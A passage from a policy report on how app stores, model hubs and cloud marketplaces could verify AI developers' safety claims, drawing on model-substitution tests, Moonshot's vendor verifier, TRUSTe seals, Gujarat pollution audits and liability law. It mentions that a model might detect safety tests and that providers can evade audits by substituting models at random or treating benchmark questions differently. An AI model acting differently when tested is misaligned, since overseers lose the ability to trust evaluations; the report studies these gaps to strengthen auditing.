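Coverage is a bigger weakness. The leaderboards give priority to models that Microsoft sells directly, so customers are less likely to find scores for other models. The published method also doesn't include comparing the results with the developer's own figures, so if a developer claimed a rate of 1% and Microsoft measured 5%, Microsoft might not notice the difference.

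### What a host can see of a closed model

Arrangements for running closed models differ, so a cloud provider that runs one may not be in the ideal position to check it. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that its own staff control, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The developer can't enter those accounts or see customers' prompts.

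Amazon therefore seems to have the weights of these models on its own machines. Its private contracts with the developers determine whether it may open them or publish the results of safety tests. AWS's public account of the arrangement covers customers' data but not these permissions.

One public contract term protects against misuse by customers. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers only offer their models on the condition that Amazon conducts human review of customers' inputs and outputs. In principle, a cloud provider could ask in return for the right to check the developer's claims.

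Claude in Microsoft's catalogue works differently. Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes two options, one on Microsoft's infrastructure and one on Anthropic's. Even in the first, Microsoft says Anthropic "operates the inference", meaning that Anthropic runs the model on Microsoft's hardware. Microsoft had said in its earlier post on scanning models that its AI platform had no live connection to any model's developer, but that is no longer true of every model it offers.

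Business customers read such terms. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's staff for review, even under the Azure-hosted option. One practitioner said a big Dutch bank would not allow Claude through Foundry for this reason. Customers who refuse a product over where their data goes might also care about verified safety claims, though they would have to ask for them.

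Amazon needs only the endpoint to run behavioural tests, but holding the weights would let it confirm that the file it tested is the file it serves. It could also hide its tests among ordinary requests that the developer can't see. The developer then couldn't give the tests special treatment, although the model itself might still detect them.

AWS has used its position as host to check sellers' security claims. Its 2024 seller guide describes AWS Marketplace Vendor Insights, which collected live data from inside the seller's account. If a private storage folder became public, the buyer's dashboard changed the status of the seller's access controls from "Compliant" to "Undetermined". A similar feed could show buyers when an AI seller replaces a model or switches off a filter. Many safeguards are settings like these, which the host can monitor continuously without judging the model's answers.

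### Stakes in the companies they would check

Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to AI CERTs. Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI. Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic. All three companies also sell their own models, and AWS's *Use product ID condition keys to control access* lists Amazon among Bedrock's providers, alongside Google, Meta, Moonshot and xAI.

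These interests could bias a marketplace for or against a developer. If Microsoft found that Claude was less safe than Anthropic claimed and published the result, it could lose sales, some of the value of its investment and the goodwill of a large customer. If Amazon published a similar finding about a Google model, it might sell more of its own models. In either case, customers could doubt even an honest score. App stores' commissions create a milder conflict of interest, since Apple doesn't usually own part of the developer whose app it reviews.

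Google's treatment of agents shows how a cloud provider's commercial aims can influence its quality badges, which buyers could easily mistake for neutral assessments. To join Google Cloud's partner programme, an agent must run on Google Cloud and use Gemini or another model from Google's catalogue. A Google Cloud post on the marketplace describes a framework for validating that agents use Gemini and Google's preferred communication standard. The same post introduces a "Google Cloud Ready - Gemini Enterprise" badge for agents of the highest "performance and quality".

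None of this is evidence that a cloud provider has adjusted a safety score. Microsoft uses public benchmarks, which helps because outsiders can repeat the tests.

### Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names

Every seller of model access claims that its endpoint serves the model it names, and outsiders have already tested this claim. It matters for safety because a developer's test results apply to the model it tested. A seller can cut costs by *quantising* the weights (storing each number less precisely) or by answering with a smaller model.

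In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared endpoints with Meta's published Llama weights. They gave the same prompts to an endpoint and to a reference copy, then tested whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Comparing single answers would not work, because a model words its answers differently each time.

For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character. Let *S*(ref) be the average count for pairs of reference answers, *S*(api) the average for pairs from the endpoint, and *S*(mixed) the average for pairs with one answer from each. The distance between the two sources is:

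*D* = *S*(ref) + *S*(api) − 2 × *S*(mixed)

If the endpoint serves the reference model, mixed pairs are as similar as the others and *D* is close to zero. To see how large *D* can get by chance, the researchers repeatedly drew both sets of answers from the reference copy and calculated *D* each time. They flagged a difference only if the endpoint's *D* was larger than nearly all of these values.

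In trials with known changes, the test needed only ten answers to each of 25 prompts to detect quantised or watermarked models about 77% of the time. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI text.) The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the model had been trained for only one short round on computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

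In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies. They allowed for two common levels of precision and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 (35%) did:

| Company | Endpoints flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 4 of 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 of 4 |
| Groq | 2 of 4 |
| Fireworks | 1 of 4 |
| Replicate | 1 of 2 |
| Microsoft Azure, Deepinfra, Together | 0 of 12 |
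| Anyscale | 0 of 1 |

Fewer than one should have been flagged by chance alone. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

The result doesn't show that Perplexity or Amazon had swapped the model. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference answers, which could also happen if the endpoint ignored the requested temperature. Even then, customers would not have got what they thought they were buying. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the answers: Fireworks stored and reused some answers, and Together used quantisation.

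Liang co-founded Together, which passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication. Anyone can repeat the tests, since the code is public and each one cost less than a dollar. The figures are more than two years old and concern models that few people still choose, so they are weak evidence of how these companies serve models today.

### Honest differences and partial cheating

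Later researchers found two problems with tests of this kind. Honest providers can fail them, and dishonest ones can pass.

Honest providers sometimes fail tests for model substitution because they set up the same model in different ways. Many add a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the customer may not see, which changes the wording of every answer. *AgentProv* (2026) shows that a text-based test can then wrongly flag an honest provider. Its own method offers the model several tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, and records how often the model picks each one. This method told the two models apart in all 630 pairs tested. It is less useful for an endpoint that returns only text.

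A provider can cheat by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work showing that providers can escape detection by substituting models at random, quantising the model, or treating benchmark questions differently.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses both problems by looking for individual answers that would be unusual for the named model at any normal setting. Across 26 endpoints that served the named model, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of tests. When a provider sent 10% of requests to a substitute model, the test detected the switch at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. These are good results for a test that uses only text, though a marketplace should retest any endpoint that fails.

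Lower precision is harder to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a small model with a tenth of the answers coming from a heavily quantised copy. About 72 requests were enough to detect the copy with a suitable prompt, but with another prompt it was indistinguishable from the original. A buyer who doesn't know which prompts work could therefore test for a long time without detecting it.

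*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) raises the more general objection that models from the same family can differ so little that a provider can hide a swap by editing the answers. A cloud that runs the model itself can avoid most of the work of identifying a model from its answers, because it can check which file it has loaded.

Buyers face the greatest risk with unofficial resellers, which no large cloud provider vouches for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined these "shadow APIs", which claim to offer well-known models. It combined Gao and colleagues' test with a second method that identifies models by their answers to chosen questions. At one reseller, the endpoints sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from OpenAI's. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a reseller is honest, because the result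 covers only the answers sampled.

### Moonshot's comparison of its resellers

Many companies besides Moonshot AI sell access to its Kimi models, and users who got poor answers from one of these companies tended to blame the model. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how the company investigated such complaints and traced many to wrong settings. Moonshot then found widespread differences between its own endpoint and those of other companies. It feared that trust in open models would "inevitably collapse" if users couldn't tell a bad model from a bad installation.

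Its first tool, the K2 Vendor Verifier, checks *tool calls*, the structured messages a model sends to make another program do something. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the software sends a fixed set of conversations to a company's endpoint and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own endpoint. The comparison covers when the model calls a tool and whether the call has the right format.

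Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* published the results with each vendor's name. In November 2025, Moonshot's main endpoint made 1,958 tool calls and Fireworks made 1,703, or 13% fewer. Every call from both had a valid format. Moonshot's own faster endpoint made 1,984 calls, 26 more than the main one, so some variation is normal, but the gap with Fireworks was about ten times as large.

Such a gap can have an innocent cause. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run an earlier Kimi model with vLLM, a popular free program for serving models. Moonshot's endpoint had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests with no format errors, while the author's first installation was "broken" even though the weights were genuine. A customer can therefore use a comparison like Moonshot's to detect a problem, but someone still has to find the cause.

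With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot expanded the tool to six checks, including image reading, long mathematics problems and a coding test that it hasn't released. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight AI chips each. Moonshot also promised a permanent public leaderboard and early access to new models so companies could fix their installations before launch.

Moonshot sells access to the same models and competes with the companies it ranks, so it has a conflict of interest. But most of its tests are public, so a company that objects to its score can run them itself. None of the six checks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, although fine-tuning or a changed system prompt could make refusals less reliable. Moonshot could add a few hundred such requests at little extra cost.

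This claim was checkable because there was a reference copy, the test was cheap, and the developer had a reason to run it, since other companies' mistakes were damaging its reputation. With a closed model, the developer's own endpoint can serve as the reference, so a customer with both accounts could compare Claude on Bedrock with Claude from Anthropic. A claim that a model rarely helps with weapons is harder to check because no reference copy of a safe model exists.

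A gatekeeper without such a test may have to list everyone or no one. In a comment on Hacker News' *Kimi vendor verifier* thread, the operator of Glama, a service that passes requests to many models, said it had removed all third-party providers because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". If this one person's account is right, the honest providers lost their listings too.

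## Seals and auditors paid by the companies they check

A gatekeeper that can't test a product could ask the developer for a certificate from someone who can. The gatekeeper would then need only a document check to confirm that the certificate is genuine. A certificate could even cover process claims, because an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can read training records and interview engineers.

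But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the next contract by reporting bad news. Economists have measured the results of this arrangement in two older markets, privacy seals for websites and pollution audits of Indian factories.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe, the best-known seller of privacy seals, began certifying websites in 1997. Members paid up to $7,999 a year and displayed the seal on their sites, often beside the form where visitors entered personal details. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

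*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the TRUSTe seal deserved more trust than sites without it. Edelman took about half a million popular websites from a large internet provider's list and checked which were TRUSTe members.

His independent measure came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software typed a different email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. (Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

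| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal, a stricter rival | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. This may be because TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simple ones. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant.

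A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged different things. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a member could send. Maxmoolah.com, for example, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of offers, and a tester who gave it one email address got 485 messages a week. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it may have deserved the seal under TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. A safety certificate for a chatbot could mislead people in the same way if it covered only a few narrow tests.

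TRUSTe also missed at least one false disclosure of the kind it was supposed to catch. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet after users complained, and cleared the company. A lawsuit by New York's attorney general later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, although its privacy policy promised not to.

### Why a lax seal attracts the wrong firms

Edelman explains his result as *adverse selection*, which occurs when an offer appeals most to the people its provider should least want to accept. Health insurance has this problem if sick people are keener to buy it than healthy ones. A famous shop gains little from a privacy seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site may gain a lot. A strict certifier would make the dubious site improve its practices or reject it, but one that relies on applicants' own answers lets it in once it pays the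 fee.

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A site with the seal was therefore slightly less likely to be trustworthy than a site without it.

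Edelman suggests that visitors kept trusting such a seal, and websites kept paying for it, because people learn slowly and judge a seal by its earlier members. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements. The untrustworthy share was 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The last figure is lower than 5.4%, probably because it includes members outside the list of popular sites. These figures are based on the assumption that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

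TRUSTe had little reason to be stricter, because it earned a fee for each site it certified and nothing for refusing one. According to a count Edelman cites, it withdrew only two certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change from a member.

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study by calling its certification process rigorous. It reported that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something before being certified. If so, certification may well have improved the member sites, but they could still have been worse than the average site without a seal.

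BBBOnLine belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of local business associations, and gave its privacy seal only to local bureau members that had handled complaints satisfactorily. BBBOnLine's members did better than the average site, but there were so few of them that a result at least this good would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The extra checks also slowed certification. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, reported issuing only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants. A gatekeeper with millions of listings would need many certifiers working to that standard.

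### More than a thousand missing reviews

TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every member each year. The FTC alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, that TRUSTe had carried out no annual review in over 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe kept recertifying members whose privacy policies called TRUSTe a non-profit, although it had become for-profit in 2008. By January 2013, TRUSTe also sold seals for mobile apps and cloud services.

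TRUSTe settled in November 2014, and the FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The company had to pay $200,000 and stop misrepresenting its certification process. The payment was less than $200 per missed review, so it may have been smaller than the fees TRUSTe collected from the members it failed to review.

The FTC did not allege that the unchecked members had misused anyone's data. But a store that relied on the seal would still have been wrong to assume that someone had reviewed those companies within the past year. It could easily have avoided this mistake by asking for the record of the latest review along with the seal.

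### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A certifier's honesty depends partly on who hires it, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much. Since 1996, industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. An auditor visits the plant in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its air and waste water, and reports the readings.

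Under the usual system, each plant chose its auditor and paid it about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480). Proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, which suggests that auditors skipped some measurements and made up the readings. The rules looked strict on paper, because an audit firm could serve a plant for no more than three years in a row and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports.

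Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a later difference is probably due to the rules.

| | Usual system | New system |
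| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | Little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Accuracy bonus | None | From 2010, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

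The repeat measurements usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit, at the same spot in the plant and with the same procedure. An auditor who falsified ten readings would have had about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of escaping every recheck. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

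The old system produced very unreliable reports. Its auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (small particles in smoke), while the colleges' readings showed that 41% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Real emissions would be unlikely to cluster so closely below a legal limit.

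Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from better firms joining.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few plants under the old rules had very high readings, which account for part of the difference in average pollution. Capping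 extreme values reduces that difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The regulator saved its harshest penalties for the dirtiest plants, so they had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. More honest audits might have changed little if the regulator had ignored them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped under the new rules when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and rechecks would do less good if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more work.

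### What carries over to AI evaluators

AI evaluators face a similar conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and have a lot of influence over the terms. Philanthropy and the developers themselves fund the evaluators. Evaluators also need the developers' permission to see unreleased models, so they may soften a criticism to keep that access even when their funding comes from elsewhere. Some of the paper's authors work for evaluators, which would gain business if audits became normal, but they are describing a weakness in their own field.

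Paying auditors from a central fund would therefore solve only part of the problem. In Gujarat the law required the audit and the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit one, yet about 30% of the plants in the study still submitted nothing in a given year. A gatekeeper has a similar but weaker power, because it can refuse to list a product if the developer turns the evaluator away.

Repeat measurements are harder to apply to AI. A particulate reading in Gujarat had a standard procedure and a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria for auditing advanced AI that are detailed enough to serve the same purpose. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that an AI system can give different answers to the same input, so a single test can't verify it. More prompts reduce the effect of chance but won't settle a disagreement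 between evaluators about which answers are harmful.

An accuracy bonus could backfire. Suppose one evaluator finds a jailbreak and reports that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, while a second team misses it and reports none. A formula that rewards agreement, as Gujarat's did, would cut the first evaluator's pay even though it did better work. The second team could instead repeat the first evaluator's prompts on the same version of the model. This would expose invented results, but not a test that the evaluator had made too easy.

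Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, auditors offered more capacity than the experiment could use. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of advanced AI, and many of these organisations focus on one subject. For example, Apollo Research mostly studies deception by AI models, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. A gatekeeper could assign evaluators at random within each subject, but some subjects might have only one or two to choose from.

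AI certificates will also go out of date faster than TRUSTe's seals. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because AI systems change constantly. They want each certificate to name the model version and safety settings it covers, and to lapse or trigger a review when these change materially.

### Who would choose and pay

Several proposals aim to make evaluators less dependent on developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have the leading companies pay into a common fund, like the central fund in Gujarat. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, would help to start it. The Forum's report on outside assessments (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) supports them "where appropriate", which leaves open who decides when they are. If the developers also chose the evaluators,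 the conflict of interest would remain but be harder to see.

*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post, recommends that no evaluator depend on a single funder and that AI companies hold no seats on evaluators' boards. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and would require audit firms to disclose their financial ties. They also discuss having auditors paid by insurers, who lose money if an auditor understates a risk, or by funds run by a regulator. They don't recommend one model, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment, but they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

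Some gatekeepers already use outside checks. Huawei's app store requires a security assessment and proof that the authorities have approved it, so the state makes the final check, not an independent auditor. Google Play's security-review badge is optional, and reviewed apps still often had discrepancies in their privacy labels. EU law will require outside assessors for some high-risk systems. A voluntary EU code of practice also commits developers of general-purpose models who sign it to independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, and a gatekeeper could ask to see the results.

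If a store accepted a certificate from any auditor, developers could choose a lenient one, as the plants in Gujarat did. The store could instead charge a listing fee, choose the auditor itself and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. But an app store takes a commission on the products it lists, and a cloud company may own part of the developer, so each has a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. It would be safer for an outside body to assign auditors, as in Gujarat, where the researchers who assigned them earned nothing from the plants.

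## What gatekeepers can check and what they gain by checking

An outside auditor is most useful for claims the gatekeeper can't check itself. The table sorts claims by what a gatekeeper would need to see. "Checked now" means at least one large gatekeeper of that kind already compares such claims with evidence for some of its listings. "Checkable" means the gatekeeper has the access but doesn't routinely make this comparison.

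| Type of claim | App store | Model hub | Cloud marketplace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity and documents | Checked now | Checkable | Checked now |
| Facts in the files | Checked now | Checkable | Checkable if it holds the files |
| Behaviour under test | Checkable | Checkable | Checkable |
| What happens on the server | Out of reach | Out of reach | Checkable if the cloud runs the model |
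| Process claims | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |

Some of these entries are debatable. App stores get "checked now" for facts in the files because Google tells some developers that their apps send data their labels leave out. That rating is generous, since Google may find the missing data by running the apps rather than by inspecting the files, and the check concerns privacy rather than AI safety.

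Hugging Face could check documents more easily than anyone, but it doesn't enforce its own rule that each model needs a licence file. It could also use a tool like modelDNA to check whether a model was derived from its stated parent.

App stores, model hubs and cloud marketplaces could all test behaviour. A badly wrong claim, such as DreamFace's age rating, takes little testing to expose. Calling rare behaviour "checkable" is optimistic, because a test can need tens of thousands of prompts and the model may detect the test. Microsoft arguably deserves a "checked now" for running HarmBench on part of its catalogue, but its published method doesn't include comparing the results with developers' own figures.

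What a gatekeeper can check in the server row depends on who runs the model. Amazon could confirm which model file is used to handle a request on Bedrock, but Microsoft has less control over Claude, which Anthropic operates. An app store can observe only the traffic entering and leaving the phone, and a model hub can't observe a model after someone downloads it.

A gatekeeper could check any process claim if the developer handed over its training records, but the check would depend on the developer's consent and on the records being complete.

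### What a partial check achieves

Even where a gatekeeper has access, its check will miss some false disclosures and flag some true ones. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 disclosures are false, and that a check catches 40% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones:

| | False | True | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 120 | 35 | 155 |
| Passed | 180 | 665 | 845 |

If the gatekeeper rejects every flagged disclosure, 180 of the remaining 845 are false, so the error rate falls from 30% to 21%. However, 35 honest developers have to defend their disclosures.

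More generally, let *f* be the share of disclosures that are false, *c* the share of false ones the check catches and *w* the share of true ones it wrongly flags. The error rate among those that pass is:

*f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *w*)]

To cut the error rate to 5% in this example, the check would have to catch 88% of the false disclosures. Lalaine, the system that tested iPhone apps, caught about three quarters of faulty privacy labels. The same catch rate would leave an error rate of 10% here, and safety claims are usually harder to test than data flows.

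The result also depends on how common false disclosures are. If only 20 of the 1,000 were false, the same check would catch eight of them and flag 49 honest developers. A gatekeeper that automatically rejected every flagged product would be wrong in about six of every seven rejections.

If the 845 disclosures that passed carried a "checked" mark, many users would probably take it to mean that the disclosure was true, though about one in five was not. Edelman thought that visitors misread TRUSTe's seal in much the same way.

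A mark can even increase the number of people who rely on false claims. Suppose 100 people read each disclosure. Without a mark, half of them rely on it, so 15,000 people rely on a false one (300 × 50). With the mark, 90 of every 100 readers rely on it, so the number rises to 16,200 (180 × 90). The percentages are invented, but the number rises whenever the mark increases reliance by more than two thirds. The mark also does good, because the number of people relying on true disclosures rises from 35,000 to 59,850.

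The gatekeeper could avoid much of this problem by stating what it tested and what it found, such as "Gave harmful answers to 3 of 300 requests, version 2.1, tested in May." Readers can weigh that claim and see when it is out of date. Or the gatekeeper could show no mark and ask developers to correct the errors it finds, as Google does with undeclared data. If all 120 developers whose false disclosures it caught corrected them, the error rate would fall to 18%, and users would have no new reason to trust the 180 false disclosures it missed.

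### Who gains from a check

The gatekeeper pays for a check, but most of the benefit goes to users, who may never notice it. Whether the check is still worth the money depends first on what the gatekeeper loses by rejecting a product.

An app store that rejects an app loses its commission, which matters for a popular chatbot but hardly for a face-swapping app. A model hub earns little from most free uploads, so it loses almost nothing by rejecting one, but it also has less money to run tests. A cloud company may have the most to lose, because AI developers are also its customers.

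Developers can also leave. Model hubs have the least power over them, because a company like Moonshot could publish its weights on its own website. A seller on a cloud marketplace can move to a rival cloud or sell access directly. Apple has much more power, since a developer who wants an ordinary app on American iPhones has had few alternatives to the App Store. But a chatbot company can still serve the same customers through a web browser.

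Apple can require almost anything of developers, but it usually doesn't receive the model. A model hub can examine the model itself but has little power to impose requirements. If one hub demanded expensive tests, the developers with the most to hide would be the first to leave. A rule that covered every hub would largely remove the option of leaving.

Many gatekeepers also compete with the developers they would check. The three big clouds do, and Hugging Face would under Nvidia's ownership. A gatekeeper could reduce suspicion of bias by testing its own products the same way and publishing those results too.

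Concern for their reputation should push stores in the other direction. The British technology department, DSIT, notes that few users can judge an app's trustworthiness, which leaves them dependent on stores and developers. But for the same reason, users can't easily tell a store that checks carefully from one that doesn't. They hear about failures, and a failure looks worse if the store had vouched for the product. A store that says little and removes bad apps when journalists find them may therefore protect its reputation at lower cost than one that checks carefully.

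Moonshot, which tested its resellers to protect the reputation of its own models, is a useful exception.

### American law and the store's own promises

Legal risk can also discourage gatekeepers from checking. In the United States, that risk depends on what the gatekeeper says about its checks. Section 230, a 1996 law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides.

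In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied Section 230 to claims about an app called Toast Plus. The plaintiffs said the app was a fake designed to steal cryptocurrency, and that one of them had lost about $5,000 and another about $500,000. They sued Apple for approving the app and failing to remove it. The court dismissed those claims because Section 230 protects decisions about what to publish or withdraw. It is therefore hard to sue a store for reviewing an app badly or not at all.

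But the court ruled that Section 230 did not protect Apple from claims over its own statements about the App Store and its review process, because Apple was the source of those statements. It also ruled that Apple's terms of service could not excuse it from liability for misleading people. The court let the plaintiffs rewrite this part of their complaint, but they would still have to show which statement was misleading, why it was reasonable to rely on it and what they lost by doing so. The ruling is not a binding precedent, and the court did not decide who was right.

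A "checked" mark would be just such a statement. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things*, objects that plaintiffs can always find some sentence about moderation to call untrue. At that early stage the company can't get the case dismissed by proving that the sentence was true, so it faces the expense of handing over evidence. Goldman, a critic of the ruling, says that courts have split on the question. (He also points out that the court wrongly applied Section 230 to claims of illegal wiretapping, which the law expressly exempts.)

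If Goldman is right, lawyers will advise a store to check quietly or promise nothing. But the legal risk depends on the wording. A store that says "This app is safe" could be sued as soon as the app gives a bad answer. An accurate, dated account of 300 prompts and their results is hard to challenge.

### A duty that starts with knowledge

EU law gives hosts a different reason not to check. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA; Council of the European Union, 2022), a host is not liable for illegal content it stores if it doesn't know about it. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or lose the protection.

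"Illegal content" is a broad term that includes information connected with the illegal sale of a product or service. A false safety claim that misleads consumers could well qualify.

Before the DSA, cep's *Liability for illegal content online* warned that providers had little incentive to look for illegal content, since finding it increased their legal risk. A host that looked could also lose its exemption from liability, because EU courts exempted only hosts with a neutral role. *A Case Study of Judicial-Legislative Interactions* (Riordan, 2025) traces how those rulings left hosts unsure whether voluntary investigations were legally safe.

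In response, Article 7 of the DSA provides that a host does not lose the exemption "solely because" it investigates diligently and in good faith. A store may now run tests without losing its protection for everything else, but if a test reveals an illegal claim, the store knows about it and has to act. Article 8 adds that the law may not impose a general duty to monitor or to look for illegal activity.

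In the worked example, a store that runs the check has 155 cases to investigate, whereas it would otherwise have nothing to do until somebody complained. Some of those cases may bring further duties. Article 32, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), requires a consumer marketplace that learns of an illegal product to tell everyone who bought it there in the previous six months, if it has their contact details. The "reason to consider" test in the AI Act will create a similar problem for distributors of high-risk systems.

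Van de Kerkhof's *To Host or Not to Host* reviews case law that is fairly lenient to hosts about how much they must know before they have to act. In a dispute over YouTube, an adviser to the EU's highest court argued that what mattered was what the company actually knew, not what it would have known if it had been diligent. In its 2021 judgment, the court followed similar reasoning and required a complaint to contain enough information for the host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

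If a university found that a chatbot complies with 3% of harmful requests rather than the advertised 1%, that finding might not meet that standard. The two tests may have used different prompts, and even a real gap isn't obviously illegal. A host could receive many such reports without acquiring knowledge in the legal sense.

Some people want ignorance to give hosts and app stores less protection from liability. Van de Kerkhof would deny the liability exemption to hosts that neglect their duties under the DSA, arguing that they profit from illegal content and have far better detection tools than they had 25 years ago. In the United States, *Briefly*, from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, proposes holding app stores liable for apps that uniquely enable child sexual exploitation in breach of the store's own policies, if the store knows "or reasonably should know" about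 the breach. Under that standard, a store couldn't defend itself by saying that it had never searched its own listings for terms such as "undress".

Opponents of store liability argue that stores already reject or remove millions of apps, and that responsibility belongs with developers and people who misuse the apps. Another objection, a practical one, is that if liability is tied to a store's own policies, the store could reduce its exposure by writing weaker ones.

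A stricter standard would also encourage stores to reject too many disclosures. If a store had to pay for each false disclosure it missed, but not for honest developers it turned away, it would flag more disclosures. In the example, if the store wrongly flagged 15% of honest disclosures instead of 5%, it would flag 105 honest developers instead of 35. The duty would be hardest on small gatekeepers, because they would spread the cost of testing software over fewer listings.

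Britain has so far avoided these questions by asking less of app stores and developers. The UK government's *Code of practice for app store operators and app developers (updated)* (2023) sets out eight security and privacy principles, but it is voluntary.

### Are stores the natural control point?

American states have begun to require app stores to check their users' ages. *The Case for App Stores to Age Gate Harmful Online Products* (Thayer, 2025) defends this approach. Joel Thayer runs the Digital Progress Institute, which helped design the App Store Accountability Act, a model that Texas, Utah and Louisiana have adopted.

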